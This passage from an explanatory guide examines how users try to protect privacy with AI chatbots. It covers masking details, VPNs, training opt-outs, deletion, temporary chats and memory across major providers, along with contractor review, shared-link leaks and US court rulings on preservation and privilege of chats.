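The researchers deliberately picked similar numbers of successes and failures, so these success rates are higher than the 28% for all rewrites and can't be compared with it. The last two rows contain too few rewrites to rank against the two above. But rewording was clearly the most common method and the least successful. This makes sense because a model that can infer an attribute from one phrase can usually infer it from a paraphrase. Removing information is more likely to work, provided the user removes the details that reveal the attribute.

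People would probably do worse than 28% with equally revealing text in everyday use, because nobody tells them which attribute a message gives away. But the comments weren't about the participants, so they had less reason to try hard than someone disguising their own medical history. The researchers also chose comments they knew were revealing, and many ordinary requests are not.

People may not want to prevent every inference, either. In *Beyond PII*, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of their four comments, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. On average, the participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of those inferences were wrong or distorted, and others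 revealed accurate information that they didn't want the system to have. People who agree to give researchers their chat history are probably less guarded than most.

### Pseudonyms, VPNs and private browsing

Some people try to hide who is sending a message without changing the message itself. They can use different tools for this, which protect them from different people. They can open the account under a pseudonym with a separate email address, or use a VPN (virtual private network), which sends their internet traffic through another company's server. They can also use a private browsing window, which deletes its history and login information when they close it.

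| Tool | What it hides, and from whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | The user's real name, from anyone who sees the account details | The fact that one person wrote all the chats in the account, and any payment details or phone number the provider holds |
| VPN | The user's internet address and rough location, from the chatbot's provider; which sites the user visits, from the local network and the internet company | The account and everything in it; the VPN company can also tell that its customer is connecting to the chatbot |
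| Private browsing | The visit, from people who use the same browser later | Everything the provider would normally receive, including chats saved to the account if the user logs in |

A private window is useful if Daniel shares a laptop with a flatmate, but it doesn't change what the chatbot's provider keeps. A VPN hides his use of the chatbot from the owner of a café's wifi, but does little to hide him from the provider if he logs in to an account in his own name. Malki and colleagues combined VPNs and private browsers in one survey item and didn't ask what people expected them to hide, so the answers don't show whether participants knew the difference.

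Using a pseudonym does the most to make an account anonymous, but few people do it. In the UK survey, women's odds of having signed up with an anonymous email address or pseudonym were about a tenth of men's, and people who used several chatbots had about four times the odds of people who used only one chatbot. Both estimates are rough because they are based on about 20 people at most.

None of these tools changes the message. If Daniel signs up as "Tom", connects through a VPN, opens a private window and pastes in his letter, the provider still receives his name, his address and his diagnosis. A pseudonym protects him only if he also masks the identifying details in every message. Lermen and colleagues' results also suggest that a pseudonym protects him less as the account gathers more details about him, at least against someone who obtains the whole history.

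### Protection that does not depend on the provider

Masking hides facts much better than it hides people. If Daniel writes "a long-term illness", someone who traces the letter to him learns that he is ill but not that he has Crohn's disease. Users who struggle to make themselves untraceable can often still decide which facts a reader would learn. So it also makes sense to leave out the few details that would do serious harm if exposed, such as a password, which a chatbot almost never needs.

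Leaving out or disguising details also works when the provider doesn't keep its promises. Staff can't read a diagnosis that the provider never received, a court can't order the provider to hand it over, hackers can't steal it and a model can't memorise it. Users don't need to understand these risks to benefit. Someone might replace a friend's name because they wrongly think that a chatbot looks up answers in a database of other people's messages, but the friend is as well protected as if the user had understood how models are trained.

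Two of the students made opposite choices about masking and the training opt-out. One opted out, switched off the chatbot's memory and then stopped masking, reasoning that the company had promised not to train on the messages and would "lose a lot of money" if it did. The other masked most of the important details and left training on. An opt-out doesn't stop a provider from storing messages, so in real use a break-in could expose everything the first student typed after they stopped masking, but only the details that the second student had missed or chosen to share.

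## What the privacy settings do: opting out of training, deleting, temporary chats and memory

The student who stopped masking after opting out of training relied on the setting for protection instead. Most chatbots let users opt out of training, delete a conversation, hold a temporary chat that stays out of the history, or switch off the memory that carries facts from one conversation to the next. The provider receives the message whichever of these they choose, so each setting only affects what the provider promises to do with its copy.

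OpenAI sets out its promises for ChatGPT in help pages that it revises often. Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, provides an outside check in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026), which compares the policies, help pages and settings screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. It covers consumer accounts, not business ones. Because it examines only public documents, it can show that a provider's promises are unclear or contradictory, but not whether the provider keeps them.

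### Opting out of training

ChatGPT's training setting is labelled "Improve the model for everyone" and is on by default. Malki and colleagues surveyed UK participants and found that only 28.9% knew they could opt out of training, and 7.1% had done so. Earlier interview studies that they cite found that some people didn't know about the setting, some expected to lose their chat history if they opted out, and others weren't worried about training.

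It used to be reasonable to expect that opting out of training would also keep chats out of the history. OpenAI once promised not to train on new conversations "while history is disabled", as quoted by Malki and colleagues, which linked training to history. By October 2026 the two were separate, and chats remained in the history after a user opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

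Malki and colleagues showed participants a mock-up of a settings screen and asked what opting out would most likely do. Just over half (54.0%) said the company would stop using their data for training but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36.0% thought the company would stop and the model would also lose what it had learned. The remaining 10.0% expected the company to keep training on their data anyway.

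The majority's answer is the closest to what OpenAI documents, but it may still overstate the protection, because OpenAI's commitment not to train on chats after an opt-out covers only "new conversations". Someone who opts out after two years of using ChatGPT would also have to delete their existing chats to be sure that OpenAI couldn't train on them later.

The 36.0% who think opting out removes everything a model has learned from their chats have made a more serious mistake. Opting out doesn't undo past training, but people who think it does may see no harm in putting it off for years. Every model trained in the meantime may have learned from their chats.

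The 10.0% are right in a common situation. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Suppose Daniel Price, the tenant with the broken boiler, has opted out and likes the firmer version of his letter. If he clicks the thumbs up, OpenAI may train on the letter, including his address and his illness. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the company behind Grok, which mentions it on a help page but not on the screen where users opt out.

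Users could also easily miss the opt-out's limits. It applies to a signed-in user's account on every device, but people who use ChatGPT without signing in opt out only in the browser where they change the setting, so they would have to opt out again on their phone. Programmers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have a separate setting for whether OpenAI may train on additional material from their coding environment.

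Opting out of training leaves most other uses of a chat in place:

- OpenAI still stores the conversation and shows it in the history.
- ChatGPT can still draw on it in later conversations if memory is on.
- Advertising has its own controls. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, with personalisation on by default, and that the choice of ads draws on past chats if memory is also on.
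- Providers generally keep the right to use chats for safety, which can include human review and training the software that detects abuse.

In the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, four of the ten students opted out when the panel in the second session brought the option to their attention. Two of the four considered whether the company would keep its word. The one who then stopped masking said of the company's promise, "I trust them for that", while the other was "not fully confident" that opting out would prevent any use of private material without consent.

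A fifth student said "I would opt out of this", then read the description in the pop-up window, which matched ChatGPT's own, and decided to leave training on. Christakis cites a study by King and colleagues that criticises the wording "Improve the model for everyone" for appealing to users' guilt instead of telling them what happens to their data. The student's change of mind fits that criticism, but the student gave no reason for it and might have found the explanation reassuring.

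### Deleting a chat

Deleting chat history was the most common protective step among Malki and colleagues' participants, although only 49.3% knew they could do it. The team asked them when three things would happen after someone deleted all their chats.

| Expected result of deleting all chats | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can no longer open them | 90.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
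| The chat history is permanently deleted | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

Participants expected much the same from deleting an entire account; 71.1% thought the chat history would be permanently deleted at once, and 45.9% expected that, immediately or within days, the model would lose what it had learned.

They were right about access. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. But OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase the chat from its systems. The answer that fits this best is "within weeks," which 2.8% of participants chose. The mock-up screens didn't name a company, so no single answer was correct, but Christakis found that Anthropic and xAI also allow about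 30 days for deletion.

Whether the month matters depends on why someone deletes a chat. Once Daniel confirms the deletion, his flatmate can no longer read his letter on their shared laptop, but a hacker who breaks into OpenAI's systems could still get it for up to a month.

Some copies last longer than that. OpenAI keeps chats that it must retain for security or legal reasons, and chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Any uploaded file that was saved outside the chat, and any fact that ChatGPT stored as a memory, has to be deleted separately. In all of these cases, the chat disappears from the user's list, so they have no sign that anything is left.

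Christakis describes longer exceptions at other companies. Google can keep a Gemini chat for up to three years if a human reviewer has seen it, even when the user deletes their activity, because the reviewed copy is no longer connected to the account. Anthropic can keep a Claude conversation for up to two years if its safety software has flagged it, and the software's scores for up to seven years.

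OpenAI keeps regular chats in a personal account until the user deletes them, though people may assume that old chats expire. Archiving a chat hides it from the main chat list but doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether OpenAI may train on it.

### Why a trained model is hard to correct

More than two-fifths of participants expected a model to lose what it had learned from their chats within days of the chats being deleted. A provider can delete one person's records from a database, but it can't remove the influence of their chats from a trained model, because the model's parameters mix that influence with that of every other text.

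Traces of a chat may remain in a model even after the provider deletes the chat from its databases and backups. The reliable way to remove them is to retrain the model from scratch without that chat. Malki and colleagues point out that providers can't feasibly do this for every request, because training takes enormous computing power. This creates a legal difficulty in Europe, where Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances.

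Researchers are looking for a cheaper method, called machine unlearning, which aims to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on a particular text. Specifying what to remove is difficult. Suppose a provider had trained a model on Daniel's letter and he asked the provider to remove information about his illness. The model might have learned about it from that letter, a question about diet and a draft message to his employer, each worded differently. Malki and colleagues note that existing methods tend to rely on private data being neatly structured and easy to separate, which ordinary conversation isn't. The methods must also leave the model's other knowledge intact, since it still has to answer other people's questions about Crohn's disease.

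In a 2025 paper, Malki and colleagues questioned how well unlearning works on large language models and found no widespread use of it in the industry. Christakis concluded in 2026 that opting out can't reliably undo the influence of data a model has already been trained on.

The 47.4% who answered "never" were therefore right about any particular model. But providers replace their models. If a provider trains the next one from scratch, without the deleted chat or any text that an older model produced from it, the chat's influence ends when the older model goes out of use. The 2.4% who said "within years" may have been thinking of this.

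A model is unlikely to have memorised a deleted message in a form anyone could extract if somebody typed it only once. The mistaken belief that deleting a chat removes what a model learned from it matters mainly because people who hold it may type freely and plan to delete the chat later. The only dependable protection against training is one they use before sending the message.

### When a court stopped deletion

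For several months in 2025, OpenAI couldn't keep its 30-day deletion promise to most users. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's past answers kept as possible evidence.

Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in New York, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. At a conference in January 2025, she asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI objected to a blanket duty, citing its users' wishes and the many privacy laws that give people a right to delete. By May, it still had not said whether it would set the deleted chats aside without an order, and the news organisations had argued that the number of these chats was significant. On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) directed the company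 to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user or a privacy law required their deletion. Within days, she turned down OpenAI's request to reconsider, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an overview by the law firm Duane Morris.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered people with Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and most businesses that built their own products on OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI said it kept the material in a separate system, which only a small legal and security team could open, and that the order did not change anyone's training settings.

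The two sides then agreed to end the preservation duty, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume normal deletion as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving new logs from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had listed.

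How long OpenAI kept what people deleted depended on where they lived. Suppose Daniel and a tenant in Ohio had each deleted a letter to their landlord on 10 June 2025. Both letters would have disappeared from view that day. OpenAI would normally have erased them by 10 July, but in this case it would have kept both until at least late September. After that, it no longer had to keep Daniel's letter, but the Ohio tenant's letter would have stayed in locked storage.

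OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that it was still holding this data from April to September, and gave no date for erasing it. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court in July 2026 to penalise the company, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs. The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

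An order this broad is unusual, but the power to order preservation is not. The second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, June 2026), a study of how courts and governments obtain chats, notes that the authorities can also ask a provider to preserve data, which defeats both deletion and temporary chats. A user who deletes a chat is relying on the provider's promise and on nobody having a legal claim to the chat before the provider erases it.

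### Temporary chats

There is little evidence of what people think a temporary chat does. Malki and colleagues asked about opting out and deletion, and the students' simulated chatbot had no temporary mode. In the UK survey, five participants suggested a private mode that would let them use a chatbot fully without linking their data to an email address. Such a mode would offer a kind of anonymity that a temporary chat doesn't give someone who is logged in.

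OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that a temporary chat stays out of the history, creates no memories and isn't used for training. OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The chat is therefore hidden from the user, and from anyone who opens the account later, well before OpenAI erases it. Christakis makes the same distinction in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, describing temporary chats as reducing what persists on the user's side.

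OpenAI therefore keeps a temporary chat on its servers for about as long as a regular chat that the user deletes on the same day. Its advantage is that OpenAI promises not to train on it and ChatGPT never adds it to memory. With a regular chat, the user has to opt out of training beforehand and check afterwards whether ChatGPT saved any facts from it.

Users can weaken this protection by accident. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and the account's training and memory settings then apply to it. Some customised versions of ChatGPT also send data to other companies, which may keep it for longer than 30 days and use it for their own purposes.

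ChatGPT now asks before a temporary chat starts whether it should be personalised. If the user says yes, the chatbot can use existing memories, though it still won't add new ones. Someone who expects the chatbot to know nothing about them in a temporary chat could be surprised when it mentions their job. Choosing the unpersonalised version prevents this, although OpenAI says that its safety features may still use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations.

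These settings all depend on what the provider promises to do with text it can read. In May 2026, Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode that, according to Christakis, instead processes conversations with Meta's chatbot inside hardware built so that Meta can't see them. Conventional temporary chats don't offer this protection, though people might expect something like it from a mode called "private" or "incognito".

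### Memory

Memory is the easiest setting to confuse with something else. It is separate from the resending of earlier messages within a conversation, from the chat history that users can reopen, and from training.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two main kinds of memory. Saved memories are individual details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it stored because they seemed useful. ChatGPT can also use information from past chats more generally, and this information changes over time. Depending on the user's plan and region, memory may include files and connected apps such as Gmail.

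When a user switches memory off, their chats stay in the history. OpenAI can still train on those chats unless the user has opted out, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user switches memory on again. Opting out of training doesn't switch memory off. If memory and training are both on, OpenAI may use remembered information as well as chats to improve its models.

To make ChatGPT forget a fact, a user may have to delete it in more than one place. Suppose Daniel has a chat containing a letter that mentions his Crohn's disease, and ChatGPT has also saved the illness as a memory. The memory can remain after he deletes the chat, and if he deletes only the memory, ChatGPT may still find the illness in the letter if it is allowed to refer to past chats. OpenAI advises users to delete both, along with any files or other chats that mention the same fact. It may keep a log of the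 deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring the subject up less often but deletes nothing.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT may also use details from memory to write better web searches, for example by including dietary preferences in a search for restaurants. If Daniel asks for a place to eat in Shrewsbury, the search query ChatGPT sends might include a diet he once mentioned because of his illness, even though he didn't mention it this time.

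Even computer science students can be uncertain about this setting. Two of the ten switched memory off during their sessions. One wondered aloud whether "it won't remember the previous messages also". The other carried on as though the chatbot still had the earlier part of the conversation, which it didn't.

In the simulation, switching memory off left the model with only the newest message. In the real ChatGPT, the switch affects only what carries over from other conversations, and the model can still use earlier messages in the current one. The second student's expectation was wrong in the simulation but would have been right in ChatGPT, so Hadi Nezhad and colleagues' finding is better evidence that the word "memory" is ambiguous than that people misunderstand how memory works in ChatGPT.

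The same problem affects the students who left memory on. Seven of them cited convenience or the quality of the answers. One liked being able to write an instruction once and then give further tasks in the same chat, "which wouldn't be possible if I disable the chatbot's memory". That was true in the simulation, but in ChatGPT the student could switch memory off and still do this, so the study probably makes switching it off look more inconvenient than it is.

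### How the chatbots differ

A user who learns how one chatbot's settings work can be wrong about another's. The ChatGPT row in this table is based on OpenAI's help pages from October and November 2026, and the other rows are based on Christakis's comparison from February 2026. All entries are for personal accounts.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | What opting out costs | How long the provider keeps chats | Temporary mode |
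|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Nothing; chats stay in the history | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No training; copy kept for up to 30 days; can use existing memories |
| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | New chats no longer stay in the history | Up to 72 hours with "Keep Activity" off; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have seen | No training |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Nothing stated | Up to 5 years in back-end systems with training on, or 30 days with it off; up to 30 days after deletion; up to 2 years if flagged | No training; not in the history |
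| Grok | Yes | Nothing stated | Up to about 30 days after deletion | No training; copy kept for about 30 days |
| DeepSeek | Policy allows it, but the default is unclear | Unclear | Unclear for chats that staff have reviewed | None described |

Christakis's findings on ChatGPT agree with OpenAI's later pages about the training default, chat history, the effect of rating a reply and the 30-day period for temporary chats. The February comparison omits the personalised temporary chat, which is a reason to treat the older rows with some caution.

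Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting controls both whether Google saves chats to the history and whether it can use them to improve its models. It is the clearest case of a setting that combines choices users might want to make separately. Someone who returns to the same conversation about a health problem every week has to accept possible training to keep the thread. The people who worried that they would lose their history if they opted out would be right about Gemini, but ChatGPT lets users opt out and keep their history.

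Grok users can opt out of training in the settings of X, the social network that includes the chatbot. But X's terms of service from January 2026 give the company a broad licence to use people's prompts and Grok's answers "for any purpose", including training. Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out.

Anthropic's settings changed the most. Until September 2025, the company did not train on consumers' conversations with Claude unless they submitted feedback, and some people had chosen Claude over ChatGPT for its privacy protections. Anthropic then reversed the default. Existing users had until 28 September to accept new terms on a screen that included a switch called "Help Improve Claude", and anyone who accepted without turning it off agreed to training. New users see the choice when they sign up. Christakis considers this one of the more visible opt-outs of the five, but people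 who clicked through the screen without reading it may still believe that Anthropic doesn't train on their conversations.

Allowing training also lets Anthropic keep data in its back-end systems, such as de-identified training collections, for up to five years instead of 30 days. Neither limit applies to the conversations in the user's own history, so someone who opts out can still open chats more than 30 days old. The five-year period doesn't apply to conversations the user deletes. Christakis objects to tying retention to training, because people deciding whether to help improve a model may not realise that they are also deciding how long the company keeps their data.

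The switch has limits similar to ChatGPT's. Turning it off stops Anthropic from using new chats in future training, but it may not affect training already in progress, and the company can still use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems. If a user reopens an old conversation, the current setting applies to it. Someone who left training on and asks one more question in a chat from early 2025 could therefore make the whole chat available for training, even though Anthropic collected most of it under the earlier promise.

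### One letter under each setting

Suppose Daniel pastes his letter into ChatGPT on 10 November 2026, using a personal account. The table shows what happens to the letter under OpenAI's rules from that autumn, assuming the rules stay the same and no legal or security exception applies. Training and memory are both on unless otherwise stated in the first column.

| What Daniel does | 10 November 2026 | 17 December 2026 | 10 November 2027 |
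|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the settings alone | OpenAI saves the letter and may train on it; ChatGPT may remember his illness | No change | The letter is still in his history, and newer models may have learned from it |
| Opts out of training before sending | OpenAI saves the letter but doesn't train on it unless he rates a reply; ChatGPT may remember his illness | No change | The letter is still in his history |
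| Opts out a week after sending | OpenAI saves the letter and may train on it | The opt-out covers newer conversations, with no promise about the letter | The letter is still in his history, and newer models may have learned from it |
| Deletes the chat on 17 November | OpenAI saves the letter and may train on it; ChatGPT may remember his illness | OpenAI has erased the chat, but a saved memory of his illness can remain | The memory remains until he deletes it, and any model trained on the letter keeps what it learned |
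| Uses an unpersonalised temporary chat | The letter stays out of his history, training and memory; OpenAI may keep a copy | The 30 days ended on 10 December, so the copy is gone | Nothing remains, unless he saved the chat |
| Switches memory off before sending | OpenAI saves the letter and may train on it; ChatGPT doesn't use it to personalise other chats | No change | The letter is still in his history, and ChatGPT may draw on it if he switches memory on |

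Daniel could also combine the settings. If he opts out before sending the letter, doesn't rate the reply, and deletes both the chat and any memory of it on the same day, OpenAI will have erased the letter by 10 December, just as it would if he had used a temporary chat. But he would have to remember four steps instead of choosing one mode at the start, and forgetting to opt out is the only omission he couldn't correct later.

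## Who else can read a conversation

Daniel could get every setting right and still not know who might read his letter. The settings limit what OpenAI does with its copy, but OpenAI pays contractors to read chats, sells advertising and has to obey court orders. Daniel could also expose the letter himself by sharing a link to it.

### Private, confidential and privileged

Someone who calls a conversation private may mean any of three things that lawyers name separately. Information is private if others don't see it, confidential if the recipient has a duty not to pass it on, and legally privileged if a court can't compel anyone to disclose it.

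A diary in a locked drawer is private, but the police can seize it with a warrant. A bank sees its customers' payments and has to keep them confidential, but it must hand over the records if a court orders it to. What a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice is normally confidential and privileged.

A chat can feel like all three, because Daniel types alone in his kitchen, the replies are as tactful as a good doctor's, and the chatbot discusses his rights much as a solicitor would. But OpenAI receives every word. It has made promises about his chats, and data protection law restricts what it may do with them, but it doesn't owe him a doctor's duty of secrecy, and discussing housing law doesn't make the chatbot his solicitor. OpenAI's policies also let several kinds of people see the text.

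The average rating of 40 out of 100 in the survey by Tran and colleagues suggests that many users doubt their chats will stay private. But answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6, so a good number of participants probably did expect privacy. The survey didn't define "private", so a participant who disagreed may have been thinking of hackers, staff or the police.

Interviews give a better idea of what legal protection people think they have. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults in August and September 2024 for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. All of them used a general-purpose chatbot, most often ChatGPT, for mental health support at least once a month. The recruitment material didn't mention privacy, and the interviewers brought it up only after asking how participants used the chatbot and why they had chosen it.

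Seven of the 21 believed that health privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US law on the confidentiality of medical records, protected what they told the chatbot. One woman had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar. HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle records for them, so it doesn't cover a personal ChatGPT account. Even a clinic covered by HIPAA can release records under a court order, because the law makes them confidential but not legally privileged.

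Some of the answers are ambiguous, though. A man who used Gemini said he would expect chatbots to follow the same laws as counsellors because the information is just as sensitive. He may have meant that the law already requires this or that it should. The interviewers also asked directly about legal protections, so some participants may have been guessing. Another participant rightly doubted that any law protected her chats.

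Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how the provider stored or used their conversations. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might get them, and five worried about hacking. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" for a tendency to see sharing emotions as less risky than sharing financial details or a location. One man feared that hackers might get his credit card number or find out where his children went to school. He was much less worried about exposing his struggles with his weight, although he had kept them from his wife to avoid burdening her.

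Ten of the 21 participants took some precautions. One, a woman in her sixties or seventies, asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book and then discussed her own problems as if they were the character's. This might mislead a stranger who saw the text, but the provider still has the story in her account. Of the eleven who took no precautions, five thought resistance was pointless and five hoped that their data would help improve the technology for other people. Thirteen of the 21 had never read a privacy policy for these chatbots.

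### Reviewers and contractors

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026). The report, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, draws on leaked internal documents. Part of the contractors' work is to make ChatGPT flatter users less. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

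The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read a conversation, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. According to OpenAI's documentation, its filter can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

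Suppose a reviewer receives Daniel's letter. The filter would probably remove his name and street address, but it might leave in "the flat above the bakery". It would also have to leave in the boiler, the illness and the job, because the reviewer couldn't judge ChatGPT's advice without them. If the memory summary mentions Ludlow, the reviewer may have enough to find him.

A reviewer is unlikely to read any given chat, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how it selects conversations for review, and users can't check whether someone has read theirs.

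In December 2026, OpenAI listed four reasons why authorised staff and outside service providers may look at chats:

- to investigate abuse or a security incident
- to help a user who contacts support, or to fix a problem with the product
- to deal with legal matters
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out

So opting out of training also keeps new chats away from reviewers who work on model improvement, but not from other reviewers. OpenAI logs access to chats and advises people not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed.

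Users could easily miss this advice on a help page. According to Constantin, when 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells people that humans may read their chats, the company replied only after publication and pointed to a help page. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users have since filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about outside reviewers. In Europe, a company that removes usernames may still have to tell users who receives their chats. Constantin cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice that organisations must tell people who will receive their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them.

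Other providers use reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed that people review Claude chats to improve its models if the user has switched on the relevant setting, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google warns users more openly, stating in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that reviewers, including some at outside companies, read a subset of chats to judge whether Gemini's answers were poor or harmful and to suggest better ones. Google disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside companies.

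Gemini users can turn off "Keep Activity" or use a temporary chat to keep future conversations out of this work, but reviewers may still read them for safety. If someone with "Keep Activity" off reports a bad answer, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats along with the report, and trained staff may review all of it. Someone who reports a bad recipe could therefore also send Google a health question they asked that morning.

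Most of the UK participants in Malki and colleagues' survey thought that staff could read chats, though fewer than half had heard of it happening. They were right, but people who know about reviewers may still imagine a few employees checking for abuse rather than hundreds of contractors grading ordinary conversations. Daniel can best protect himself by opting out before he sends the letter, not rating the reply, and leaving out anything he wouldn't want a stranger to read.

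### Anyone who finds a shared link

ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users create a link to a conversation. The link opens a public web page with the transcript, which anyone who has the address can read. If a search engine finds the page, it can also show it to strangers in search results. Many people probably think of sharing a link as showing the chat to one friend.

In August 2025, people learned that Google's search results included ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Tran and colleagues report that these conversations exposed passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. After a public backlash, the chatbot companies worked to remove shared conversations from the search results.

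By then, researchers had saved many of them. For *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected shared links from search engines and web archives that month and analysed 100,342 conversations, 87% of them from ChatGPT. They kept only what users had typed. Software first substituted placeholders for email addresses, phone numbers and other details that have a fixed format. A language model running on the team's own computer then looked for other private details and rated the risk.

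The team found private details in 8,131 conversations (8.1%). About 39% of the individual disclosures concerned location, and 25% concerned names, jobs, family and other personal characteristics. Financial details, health, and passwords or other access credentials each made up 4% or less. The model rated 76% of the disclosures as low risk, 21% as high risk and 3% as critical. The critical level included working passwords and health records of identifiable people.

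These numbers are rough. The model agreed with human experts 77.5% of the time, and the low-risk group included some references to public figures. The rate also ranged from 7% of the ChatGPT conversations to 37% of the much smaller Copilot sample. Mollaeefar and colleagues consider 8% a lower bound for chatbot conversations in general, since people chose to share these ones. That is plausible, but false alarms could mean that the true figure for this collection is lower.

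Conversations with more than 15,000 characters had 2.5 times the rate of disclosures of short ones, which isn't surprising because they contain more text. In these long conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. The team suggests that people become less careful as they go on. Another possibility is that they add real names and addresses at the end, when they want a finished letter or application.

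Either way, sharing a link is riskier than it looks. Daniel might want to show his sister the improved letter, but the link could also show her, and anyone else who finds it, an earlier question about his bowels. He can avoid this by copying the letter into an email. If he has already created a link, he should delete it, though that won't remove copies other people have made. The links in the study no longer work, but the researchers still had the text, which they plan to delete.

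### Courts and the police

A judge can order a provider to keep chats that users have deleted, as OpenAI had to do in 2025. Courts can also let one side in a case read them. By late 2026, US judges had disagreed about whether to allow this when people used chatbots to prepare for court.

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. He later gave the reports to his lawyers, who had not asked for them. When the FBI arrested him that November, it searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged.

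In *United States v. Heppner*, the New York federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) disagreed. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communication between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and Claude isn't a lawyer. Rakoff also held that the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected what they typed, used it for training and might disclose it to others, including government regulators. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that didn't make them privileged. He had also typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff ruled that Heppner had given up any privilege in that information by sharing it with Anthropic.

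Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner was seeking legal advice. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have acted like an expert working for them. The privilege can cover such an expert's communications.

The reasoning about confidentiality is open to challenge. The policy that Rakoff cited dates from February 2025, several months before Anthropic started training on consumers' chats by default. If a provider's right to disclose information under its terms defeats confidentiality, many email services might not be confidential either. But his decision didn't depend on confidentiality, because he held that the claim of privilege failed on the separate ground that Claude isn't a lawyer.

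Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which stops an opponent from demanding material prepared for a court case. Rakoff rejected this too, because the lawyers hadn't directed the work and it didn't reveal their strategy. A week earlier, a federal magistrate judge in Detroit had decided the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman was suing without a lawyer. He refused to make her hand over her AI material, reasoning that chatbots "are tools, not persons", so using one doesn't disclose anything to an opponent. He didn't rule on attorney–client privilege, according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

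In *Morgan v. V2X*, another court protected the AI use of someone without a lawyer. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, an overview by the law firm Baker Donelson, attributes the different outcome in Heppner's case to whether the chatbot user is also acting as their own advocate. If the tenant in Ohio sued her landlord, represented herself and drafted her claim with ChatGPT, the rulings protecting people without lawyers would support keeping her drafts from the landlord. If she hired a lawyer but kept asking ChatGPT about the case on her own initiative, the reasoning in Heppner's case would count against her. None of the three decisions binds an Ohio court.

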